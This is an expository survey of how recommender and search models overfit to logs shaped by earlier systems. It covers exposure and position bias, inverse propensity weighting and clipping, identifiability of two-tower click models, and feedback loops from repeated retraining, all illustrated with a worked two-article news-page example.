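# Overfitting to Biased Interaction Histories, and Whether It Limits Generalisation

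## How interaction logs are made, and how a model overfits to them

Overfitting to a biased interaction history is a failure of machine-learning models trained on records of how people responded to an earlier system. Search engines learn from clicks on the results they listed, music services from the tracks people finished or skipped, and chatbots from the ratings people gave to earlier replies. These records are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they mix what people want with what the earlier system showed them. A model can fit this mixture very well and then perform badly when a different system selects what people see.

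*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 180 papers on recommender systems (programs that pick items for each user) and found that they define "bias" vaguely and use "selection bias" to mean different things. These terms therefore need clear definitions before any evidence can be weighed.

### What a log records

A person comes to the system with some context, such as a search query, a profile or the time of day. A rule or model, called the logging policy, picks what to show. The system records whether and how the person responds to what it showed, but not how they would have responded to anything else.

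*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) represents each record as four items: the context, the action the policy took, the reward that followed (such as a click or a purchase), and the probability of the policy taking that action in that context. Many logs lack that probability. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction more loosely, as a user, an item and any attributes the platform stored, such as the time and the type of action.

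In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released a log from the streaming service Yandex Music, covering 4.79 billion events, 1 million users and 9.39 million tracks over about eleven months. Each listening record holds the user, the track, the time, the track's length, the percentage played, and a flag for whether the user found the track independently or the service recommended it. Recommendations account for 48.74% of listens and 42.30% of likes, so close to half of the log's evidence about taste concerns tracks that an algorithm had already picked. The flag helps researchers, but the records do not include the tracks the recommender passed over or the probability that it would pick the one it did.

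### Exposure and the biases that come with it

A user is exposed to an item when the system shows it to them, giving them the chance to respond. The Yandex data has about 4,650 listens per user, so even if nobody ever repeated a track, the average user would have heard roughly one track in 2,000. The log has no event for the other tracks, and a missing event can mean either that the user disliked the track or that they never came across it. A model that treats every missing event as a dislike will score items too low when the old system didn't show them. Chen and colleagues call this exposure bias.

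Propensity is the probability of exposure under the logging policy. It is easy to calculate for one part of the short-video log KuaiRand. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a fixed share of requests, the platform replaced a randomly chosen video in the list with one drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583. For each such replacement, every video in the pool had a propensity of 1 in 7,583. In work on search engines, propensity can also mean the probability that the user looked at a result, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applies it to clicks in this sense.

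Overlap is the condition that every case the new model must evaluate had some chance of appearing in the log. The travel site Expedia once released a log in which about 30% of searches returned hotels in random order. In that part of the log, a hotel usually placed far down the page had a chance of appearing at the top, so overlap holds for hotels and positions. It would fail if the order were fixed. Overlap also fails easily in large catalogues. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that in film or music recommendation, the logging policy may give only a small percentage of items any chance of being shown.

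Selection bias arises when users choose what to respond to and their opinions affect that choice. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked 5,400 listeners of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio to rate ten randomly chosen songs, then compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs they chose to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. In the study, 64.85% of users agreed that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Nearly 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", while 36.5% said the same of songs they feel neutral about.

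Popularity bias is the excess of data on, and recommendations of, items that are already popular. The Yandex log has a small set of hugely popular tracks and a long tail of tracks with one or two events each. Ploshkin and colleagues tested a recommender that ignores the individual user and lists the most popular tracks. They used a ranking score from 0 to 1, which is higher when tracks the user went on to play are near the top of a list of ten. The popularity recommender scored 0.0175, nearly half the 0.0388 scored by iALS, a standard personalised method, while random picks scored 0.0000. Some of the popularity recommender's score is surely deserved, since popular tracks are popular partly because people like them, but the test doesn't show how much comes from the service having pushed those tracks.

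Position bias is the tendency of people to respond more to items placed higher, whatever their merit. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, ran a search engine over a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result on about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when it appeared in first or second place. Radlinski and Joachims also report figures from a controlled study in which experimenters swapped Google's top two results for some volunteers. In the 36 swapped cases where experts judged the lower result more relevant, volunteers clicked the top one 12 times and the lower one 9 times.

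*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) measures the effect of position on clicks using 51,510 Expedia search sessions with randomly ordered hotels. It finds that moving a hotel up one place adds 0.14 percentage points to its chance of a click. Moving it from the middle of a 26-hotel list to the top therefore adds 13 × 0.14 = 1.82 points, compared with an average click rate of 4.39%. The random order is essential because when Expedia's own algorithm sorts the list, the top hotels may get more clicks for being better hotels. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026), which uses the same log, discards the algorithm-sorted searches for this reason.

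Unless items are shown in random order, a click rate that falls with position is easy to misread as an effect of position alone. On a platform for short-term work, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) finds that users' probability of favouriting a recommended job template drops by about 10 points between position 1 and position 16, but does not treat this as a causal effect because the order wasn't random. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies AI search agents, which retrieve documents and cite some of them in an answer. In its observational data, the citation rate falls by 42.3 points from rank 1 to rank 5. In controlled replays, putting a document above its competitor raised its citation rate by 7.9 points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs the change was 0.0. The settings differ, so subtracting one figure from another would not be valid. But attributing the whole 42.3-point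 drop to position would lead to far too strong a correction, which would promote worse documents.

### Two articles

An invented example shows how this misleads a model. A news page has room for two articles. Readers who look at article A click it 20% of the time, while those who look at article B click it 30% of the time, so B is better. The old system always puts A first, where every reader looks, and B second, where half of them look.

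The usual assumption about clicks, which *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) states under its common name, the examination hypothesis, is a product:

P(click) = P(relevant to this reader) × P(reader looks at this position)

The click rates in the log are therefore 0.20 × 1 = 20% for A and 0.30 × 0.5 = 15% for B.

A model trained on unlimited page views to predict each article's click rate will predict 0.20 for A and 0.15 for B, and so wrongly rank A above B. Yet these rates perfectly match held-out page views from the same site and weeks, and no model that gives each article a single number can do better on those records.

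| Order on the page | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Clicks per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first (as in the log) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B first (never tried) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model's prediction, either order | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Putting B first would raise expected clicks per page from 0.35 to 0.40, a gain of one seventh, because B would gain 0.15 and A would lose only 0.10. The model would then predict half the true click rate for B and double the true rate for A. But a site that sorts by the model's predictions will keep putting A first and getting the same 20% and 15%, so neither the gain nor the errors will ever appear in its logs. Later retraining on such data is a feedback loop.

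The Expedia results suggest that the example is realistic. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* finds that intrinsically more attractive hotels also gain more from a higher place. The median effect of moving up one place ranges from 0.05 points for the least attractive hotels to above 0.2 points for the most attractive. When the better option gains more from each step up, ranking it higher raises the total, as it does with B.

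Telling the model each article's position does not help here, because A appears only in first place and B only in second. B would get the same 15% click rate in the log if it were worth 30% and half the readers looked at the second place, if it were worth 15% and everyone looked, or if it were worth 60% and a quarter looked. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* describes the same difficulty with shoppers' choices, where an observation at one position identifies only the product of the item's appeal and the position's effect. An analyst who knew from another source that half the readers look at the second place could divide 0.15 by 0.5 and recover 0.30. The ambiguity would also be resolved if the old system had swapped the articles on one page in ten, because the log would then contain B in first place with a click rate of 30%.

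The arithmetic assumes that readers keep looking at the second place half the time, whatever the site puts there. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It treats attention to the top of a list as a rational response to the ranking, whereas most earlier work treats it as a distortion on top of fixed preferences. If that is right, a reader skips the second place partly because she has learned that the site puts its best article first. If the site changes its ranking for long enough, her habit may change too, in which case the figure of one half was a product of the old policy.

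### Three ways to fail

The model in the example has not overfitted in the textbook sense. Its error is of another kind, and the remedies differ.

Ordinary overfitting means learning chance patterns in a small sample. In a log of ten page views, B has about a one-in-five chance of getting no clicks. A model that predicts nobody will ever click B fits those ten page views but will be wrong about the next thousand. More data fixes this, and any reasonably large set of held-out records reveals it.

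The model that learned 0.20 and 0.15 had learned the logging policy's effects. In a sense, more data from the same policy makes this worse. With 100 page views, and clicks on the two articles independent of each other, B would get more clicks than A by chance in roughly 15% of logs, and the model would then rank them correctly. With 10,000 page views that almost never happens, so the model almost always ranks them in the wrong order. As Chen and colleagues describe the general problem, training minimises the average error over the recorded pairs of users and items, while the goal is a low average error over all pairs. The two averages have different lowest points, and the gap between them remains however large the training set grows.

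A better logging policy does not necessarily help either. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines an earlier finding about search engines. Even models with separate components for an item's merit and its position rank worse when they train on clicks from a system that was already good at putting relevant items on top.

Lack of overlap means that the log has no records of something the new model must decide. The data can't show which answer is right, so the model's predictions come from its built-in assumptions. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. The log covers everything the good policy would do, but the bad policy makes 60% of its choices among actions that the log never contains, each with a true reward of −1. Those choices account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. A standard estimator, which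 re-weights recorded rewards by propensity, in effect counts them as 0 because they are missing from the log. It therefore estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's, even with an infinite amount of data.

In practice the last two failures often occur together. The two-article log misleads about B's merit, and because it has no page with B on top, nobody can correct the error from the log alone. But a log can mislead even when overlap holds. If the old system had put B first on one page in ten, there would be overlap, but a naive model that pooled all the clicks would give A 0.19 and B 0.165. It would still get the order wrong, even though its training data contained evidence of the right one.

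### What a test can detect

A same-log test scores a model on held-out records collected by the same logging policy as its training data. Ploshkin and colleagues built a careful one, with 300 days of training data, a 30-minute gap to imitate the delay before a new model goes live, and then one day of testing. Most of the field evaluates models this way. Mancino and colleagues cite a 2023 count by Zangerle and Bauer, which found that more than 70% of published recommender-system studies rely on evaluation with historical data.

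Such a test detects ordinary overfitting. It cannot detect that a model has learned the logging policy's effects, because the held-out records contain the same effects. A model can even score better by reproducing them. In the two-article case, a model that predicted B's true appeal of 30% would score worse than one that predicted 15%. The score also cannot reveal a lack of overlap, since cases missing from the whole log are missing from the held-out part too. An analyst can sometimes find these gaps by inspecting the log directly and counting what the policy never showed. Marlin and colleagues concluded that when the recorded ratings differ in distribution from the complete set, held-out error can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of error on the complete set.

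Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same problem in image recognition. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned the corners and ignored the shapes. They use "overfitting" only for rules that fail on new data of the same kind, and call a rule that works on such data but fails on other kinds a "shortcut". A click model that has learned page positions has learned a similar shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that shortcuts do not go away when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

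A policy-shift test scores the model on data collected by a different policy, ideally a random one. In the Yahoo study, an early example, Marlin and colleagues trained on songs that users had chosen to rate and tested on songs picked at random. KuaiRand's inserted videos and Expedia's shuffled hotels can serve the same purpose. Such data is scarce partly because users get worse results while it is being collected, as Joachims and colleagues note. A KuaiRand insertion also changes only one video in a list that the ordinary recommender otherwise composed, so it tests a change of item but leaves most of the surrounding list unchanged.

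### Three senses of generalisation

A model can therefore "generalise" in at least three senses. One is that it predicts well on new records from the same policy, such as those of tomorrow's readers, with A still on top. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), standard learning theory covers only this sense, in which a rule predicts well on the distribution that produced its training data.

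The model may handle combinations of items that never appear together in the log, such as B next to an article C, when the log shows each only alongside other items. A model that has only memorised its records fails on such combinations. The same paper illustrates this with a training set of two strings, where the intended rule accepts any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. A list of the two strings fits the data and can be shorter than the rule, but it is useless for a third string. Analysts can test whether a model handles new combinations by holding out whole combinations from a single log. Mancino and colleagues distinguish tests in which every user and item has already appeared in training from tests that introduce new ones, which require more than recombination.

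Or the model may still predict well under a different policy, one that puts B first. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. The two-article model predicts new records from the old policy perfectly but fails when the order changes. A model might also pass a test on held-out combinations and still fail under a new policy, because the old policy determined which combinations were logged.

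A model that is accurate on new records from the same policy may be less accurate when the combinations change or another policy takes over. How much accuracy it loses presumably depends on the log, the model and the size of the change, so it is important to know when the loss is large and which tests would reveal it before the new system goes live.

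## What can be proved about learning from one log

Knowing how often readers look at each position was enough to correct the recorded clicks on the two-article news page without shuffling the articles. Such a correction has been proved right on average, but only under conditions that many logs fail to meet. Other proofs establish when the log itself can be used to work out how often readers look at each position.

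### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

The method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each recorded response by the probability that the log could capture it. Take one reader and one article. Let r be 1 if she would click the article on looking at it, and 0 if not. Let o be 1 if she does look, and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that she looks. The log holds o × r, which the method replaces with o × r / p. Averaged over the chance of a look, this is

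E[o × r / p] = p × (r / p) + (1 − p) × 0

= r

For article B, this is the division of 15% by 0.5 that recovers 30%, while A stays at 20%.

Joachims and colleagues prove the same for whole rankings. Their measure adds up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. On the two-article page, the true average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 with A first and 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 with B first. Raw clicks give 0.50 and 0.55, which wrongly favours putting A first, while weighted clicks give the correct 0.8 and 0.7. Only clicked results enter the sum, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether a reader disliked an unclicked result or missed it. Given enough data and a limit on the model's complexity, a learner that minimises the weighted total will find the best ranking system available to it.

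The estimate for the order with B first is correct, even though nobody saw B in that position. Propensity here means the chance that a reader looks at an item, and half the readers did look at B. The estimate also applies to an untried order because the click model combines the examination hypothesis with the assumption that the chance of a look depends only on position. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) lists this click model as one of at least three assumptions behind the proof.

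### What the weights require

Every relevant result must have some chance of being seen, because the method assigns zero value to anything the page never shows. This is a problem for sites that display only their top five or ten results. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (2020) shows that earlier weighting methods are biased in this setting and proves that a new one is unbiased. The new weight combines the reader's chance of looking at a position with the logging policy's chance of putting the item there. It therefore works only if the policy is random enough to show each item occasionally.

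The analyst must also know p. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) states that when p is estimated, the expected result is off by a factor of the real value divided by the estimated one. If the analyst believes three quarters of readers look at the second place, B's estimate becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%, the same as A's, and any higher guess ranks A first again. Joachims and colleagues obtain p from a small pilot experiment that randomly swaps results into the top position. They also require that p depend only on information in the log. A reader who scrolls down only on days when she is unusually interested breaks this condition, because her interest isn't in the log and affects both whether she looks and whether she clicks.

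Some datasets don't record which items users were shown. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) estimates propensities for such data by assuming, among other things, that when a user clicked an item, the system was also showing that user similar items. That may often be true, but no one can confirm it from a log without exposures.

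Even when p is known and positive, a single estimate can be far off. Suppose an item has a true appeal of 30%, but readers see it only 1% of the time, so each click on it gets a weight of 100. In 1,000 page views it will get an average of ten looks and three clicks, and each click adds ten percentage points to the estimate. About one such log in twenty will contain no clicks on the item, giving an estimate of zero. For a yes-or-no response with appeal r, the variance per page view is r/p − r². This is 29.91 for the item, compared with 0.21 if every reader saw it, so it needs about 142 times as many page views for the same precision.

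*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the doubly robust estimator has the same weakness. This popular refinement starts from a model's prediction of the response and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, but its variance still grows in proportion to 1/p. In the paper's illustration, the log covers the better of two policies well and the worse one poorly. With 1,000 people in the data, a learner that picks the policy with the higher estimate picks the worse one 36.5% of the time, because noise sometimes inflates the worse policy's estimate. This is ordinary overfitting, and correcting for the logging policy has made the learner more vulnerable to it.

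The variance becomes unmanageable if the analyst treats a whole ranking as one action. Ten results have 3,628,800 possible orders, so even a uniform shuffle gives each order a propensity of about one in 3.6 million. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* notes that practitioners have widely avoided this form of weighting. Click models let the analyst weight each position separately, but they require assumptions about how people click.

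### Clipping the weights

A common way to reduce high variance is to clip the weights, which means capping them at a maximum value. With a cap of 20, each click on the rarely seen item counts 20 times instead of 100. The variance per page view falls from 29.91 to about 1.2, but the estimate now averages 6% instead of the true 30%, and more data will not correct this bias. The clipped estimate has the lower mean squared error, which is the estimate's variance plus its squared bias, only when the log has fewer than about 500 page views.

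Clipping lowers the estimates only for items that the old system rarely showed, so it partly restores the distortion that the weights were meant to remove. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that the clipping limit is hard to tune and that the learned policy may end up matching the logging policy, with little improvement. Liu and colleagues replace the tuning with a formula that minimises mean squared error. Where a weight would exceed the limit, their estimator uses the model's prediction instead, so its bias depends on how accurate that model is.

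The exact cap may matter little in practice. *Beyond IPS* (2026) simulated an advertising system and found that caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors in estimated value within 0.52 percentage points of each other. At the lower levels of overlap, all three cut the error by 4.1 to 8.2 points compared with no weighting. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found no benefit from clipping in its benchmark, where caps of 50 and 10 left the average error unchanged and a cap of 5 made it slightly worse. The logging policies in that benchmark gave every option a minimum probability, which already limited the weights. Clipping only helps when there are large weights, and no cap can supply records of actions the old policy never took.

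### Can a log reveal its own propensities?

The figure of 0.5 for article B came from outside the log. Many companies try to learn such figures from the clicks themselves, together with the merit of each item, using a two-tower model. One neural network, the relevance tower, scores a document from its content. Another, the bias tower, scores circumstances such as position and device. In training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks, but the live system ranks by the relevance score alone. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse this form:

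P(click) = σ(θ(k) + γ(q, d))

Here θ(k) is a term for position k, γ(q, d) is a term for the relevance of document d to query q, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

Adding any number Δ to the term for second place and subtracting it from the relevance of every document there leaves each sum, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. If each document appears at only one position, the analyst can choose a different Δ for each position, and every choice fits the clicks equally well.

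With the term for first place set to 0, A's relevance in the two-article log is −1.39, which the sigmoid turns into 20%. B's two terms must add up to −1.73 to give 15%. B's relevance is therefore −1.73 if the term for second place is 0, which ranks A higher, but −0.73 if that term is −1, which ranks B higher. Both versions fit the log perfectly, so the model is not identifiable. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its quantities fits the data, so that the setting could be found with enough data.

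Swapping documents between positions solves the problem. If the site had shown B in both places, B's single relevance term would have to fit both click rates, which forces the two Δs to be equal. Not every document has to move. Positions can be drawn as dots, with two dots joined if some document has appeared at both positions for the same query. If the dots form one connected network, the same Δ applies everywhere. It shifts all relevance scores equally, so it does not change their order, and it disappears once the analyst fixes the first position's term at 0.

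Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, had already proved that a connected network is necessary and sufficient when the click model is a product of relevance and looking. An analyst can check this condition before training anything. They checked it on TianGong-ST, a large real-world search dataset, counting positions and types of result as circumstances that might affect looking. The 20,704 circumstances fell into 2,900 disconnected groups. On two benchmark datasets, positions alone formed a connected network, but adding 20 types of context in one and 200 in the other disconnected it. Describing the circumstances in more detail should make the correction more accurate, but it can also disconnect the network and make correction impossible.

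Repairing a log with K separate groups takes only K − 1 well-chosen swaps. In a simulation with two groups, Chen and colleagues found that three standard methods fitted the clicks almost perfectly, with squared errors below 10⁻⁸, but their relevance estimates correlated with true relevance at only 0.58 to 0.83. After a swap, the correlations were 0.98 or higher. Without a swap, the main method they tested stayed unreliable however many clicks they simulated.

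Hager and colleagues prove that a log can also approximately identify a model that scores documents by their features. Suppose a document at position 1 has nearly the same features as another at position 2. If the relevance tower is continuous, it must give them nearly the same score, so the pair works almost like one document seen in both positions. If scores change by at most L per unit of distance between documents, the Δs for the two positions can differ by at most 2L times the distance between this pair. The log approximately identifies the model as long as such pairs connect all the positions.

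They simulated a million search sessions to test this. Models that used features recovered the true position effects from a log with no swaps, whereas a model with a separate term for each query and document failed. However, the simulated users clicked exactly as the click model assumes. Richer models also make it harder to recover position effects without swaps. Documents with more features have fewer near-twins, and a deep network may score two similar documents very differently, which means a large L. There are also more combinations to connect, since five positions, three content types and two kinds of device already make 30.

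### Why a better logging policy can do harm

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) found that two-tower models learn less from better search engines, in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*. They used two public search datasets, Yahoo and Web30K, in which experts had graded each document from 0 to 4. They ranked the documents by various mixtures of grade and random noise, then simulated clicks. After training on randomly ordered results, a two-tower model scored 0.718 on Yahoo and 0.410 on Web30K, where 1 is a perfect ranking. After training on results in exact order of grade, it scored 0.684 and 0.333. A plain model that ignored position scored higher after training on the same graded order, with 0.705 and 0.419, so the attempted correction did more harm than the bias itself.

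Zhang and colleagues blame confounding, in which a common cause links two things that the analysis treats as independent. The old ranker puts relevant documents on top, so position carries information about relevance. Because a position number is easier to learn from than hundreds of document features, the bias tower learns this information as a shortcut, and the relevance tower learns less. If the old ranker were perfect, the bias tower could explain every click while the relevance tower produced random scores. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) applies the same argument to propensity estimation. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) adds that researchers usually test their methods on weak logging policies, whereas real systems often run strong ones.

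Hager and colleagues find this explanation unsatisfactory because the model receives both the position and the document's features. Correlated inputs make two effects harder to separate, but correlation alone does not make the estimates wrong. The theorem that Zhang and colleagues offer in support of the explanation is about identifiability. When relevance and position are correlated, many settings of the model may fit the clicks equally well. They postulate, but do not prove, that training then settles on a bad setting because position is easier to learn.

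A lack of identifiability cannot be the whole story either. The positions in a log are either connected or not, while the scores tend to fall gradually as the logging policy improves. Hager and colleagues attribute the rest to misspecification, which means that no setting of the model matches how people really click. Training gives each pairing of document and position a weight π(d, k), the probability that the policy shows document d at position k. At the best fit, every document satisfies

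Σₖ π(d, k) × [true click rate at k − predicted click rate at k] = 0

If the model can match the true click rates, every bracket is zero, so the weights make no difference. A good logging policy therefore does not harm a correctly specified model, as long as the model is identifiable. Otherwise, when the model cannot match the true click rates, some brackets are positive and others negative, and the weights determine how they balance. A policy that keeps placing certain documents where the model errs in a particular direction pushes the estimates further from the truth.

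The two-article page is a mild case of misspecification. Moving from first to second place halves the click rate of either article, but it lowers the sigmoid's input by 0.81 for A and 0.89 for B, so a single position term cannot fit both exactly. The best-fitting term therefore depends on the site's policy, but only slightly. It is about −0.855 if the site shows the two orders equally often and about −0.865 if it almost always puts A first.

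The distortion can be much larger if the old system ranked by something missing from the new model's inputs, such as an undocumented business rule. According to Hager and colleagues, the simulation by Zhang and colleagues had this flaw because it sorted documents by expert grades, which document features cannot fully predict. When Hager and colleagues instead sorted by the output of a neural network trained on the grades, the logging policy had much less effect. In their tests, a policy that put the worst documents on top distorted the position estimates just as much as one that put the best there, so the harm seems to come from uneven placement, whether or not the ranking is good.

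They also tested a remedy that weights each record by 1/π(d, k). This is inverse propensity weighting again, but it uses the probability of a placement instead of the probability that a user looks. As long as the policy had some randomness, the estimates no longer depended on the policy, although the error from misspecification remained.

These results explain the simulations better than they explain live systems. A production ranker may well use signals that its successor lacks, and then the harm Zhang and colleagues describe is real. They tested one of their remedies, which trains the bias tower to discard information about relevance, for four weeks on the Chrome Web Store. It raised the click rate by 2.9% over the standard two-tower model. This supports the remedy but does not settle the dispute, because relevance could leak into the bias tower under either explanation. De Haan (2024),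 in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, looked for the conditions of confounding in real search data from Baidu.

Engineers should restrain the bias tower if the problem is confounding, but if it is misspecification, they should supply the missing features and check whether the errors in predicted clicks vary with placement. But extra features leave fewer nearly identical examples to connect the positions, so fixing misspecification can make the model unidentifiable.

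### When users misjudge what they get

All of this assumes that when a user has looked at an item and clicks on it, the click truly reflects what she wants. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn if the user's perception is biased. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown success rates and updates her beliefs after each outcome. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

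In one version, the user misreads some outcomes. She perceives a success as a success with fixed probability u, and a failure as a success with fixed probability v. An option with true success rate μ therefore seems to her to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An accurate user whose options really succeeded at these perceived rates would form the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The two users' choices have identical distributions however long the observer watches, so no method based on choices alone can distinguish the users better than guessing. As with position and relevance, an observer can infer only the combination of two hidden quantities from behaviour. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the users apart.

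The other version models confirmation bias. The surer the user is that an option is good, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain starting beliefs, such a user has a positive probability of sticking with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, after 1,000 rounds, her choices had lost her 17 times as much as those of a user who perceived outcomes accurately.

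The observer can expose this bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An accurate user gives up on it, while a biased user who was already confident keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer identified the type of user with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds when it also dictated the user's choices, and after 27 when it waited for the user to choose the option. The theorem guarantees success only after 260 rounds, which is a very conservative bound. The forced failures, like a swap of two documents, create cases that the ordinary process would rarely have produced.

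Observation provably fails to identify fixed misreading, but forcing failures does not always work either. If v = 0, both users perceive every forced failure correctly, so the observer learns nothing. Intervention provably identifies confirmation bias in a confident user, but the paper does not prove that intervention is necessary, because whether observation alone would also work is still unknown. The paper also includes no tests with human users, and Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real products.

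### What the proofs leave open

None of these theorems gives the size of the loss in practice. If a model is not identifiable, many settings fit the clicks and some of them rank well, so the result depends on where training starts. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 types of context on the Yahoo data, far more than it takes to disconnect the network. Merging similar contexts to reconnect it raised the ranking score on new queries only from 0.693 to 0.697. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that ordering results exactly by grade instead of randomly lowered the two-tower model's score by about 5% on Yahoo and 19% on Web30K, with the same rule for generating clicks. A proof also cannot establish that real readers click as the model assumes. Testing that requires records of what people do when the old system has not chosen what they see.

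## Models and simulations of repeated retraining

A news site that retrains its click model every week changes its future training data, because each new model determines which article readers see first. Few researchers can study this feedback loop on a live platform for long, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Retraining repeats one step:

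θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, which means that no other model fits that data better. The best model to deploy is the one with the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that repeated retraining can settle on a model that does not minimise loss after deployment. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Retraining to minimise squared error gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, which settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the squared error after deployment is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε).

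With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and eventually settles near 0.143. When X is +1, the settled model predicts the outcome with 64.3% probability, and the outcome occurs 64.3% of the time, so a test on data from the same log would show no error in this prediction. The model's expected loss is 0.2296. The best model has θ = 0.25 and a lower loss of 0.2250, even though it predicts 75% when X is +1 and the true rate is 67.5%. Its loss is lower because it moves outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. One round of retraining would move θ from 0.25 to 0.175.

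Retraining provably converges to a single stable model under the general condition ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the settings, and γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. A large γ gives every dataset a sharply defined best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, successive models can alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

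The stable model is also close to the best one when the model's influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how strongly the loss depends on the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can otherwise be far from the best, and give conditions under which an analyst can efficiently minimise the loss after deployment instead.

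The two-article page violates the convergence condition, because a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of the articles and abruptly change their click rates. It has two stable models, and retraining keeps whichever one the site starts with. The first is the model trained on the original log, which puts A first. The second predicts click rates of 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B and puts B first, and the articles then get exactly those rates. The second model earns more clicks per page, but its expected squared error is higher (0.300 against 0.2875), because individual clicks are harder to predict when the click rate is nearer one half. Even an analyst who minimised the loss after deployment would therefore choose the page that earns fewer clicks.

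Later work has mostly made it easier to reach a stable model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the shift in the data in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that prevent large changes between model versions. On the two-article page, none of this work would move the site from the worse stable model to the better one.

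### When interests change too

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, which is false if months of recommendations change what people like. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item as a number that can change each time the system shows the item. They call the interest weakly degenerate if it eventually moves past any given distance from its starting point, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays past any such distance.

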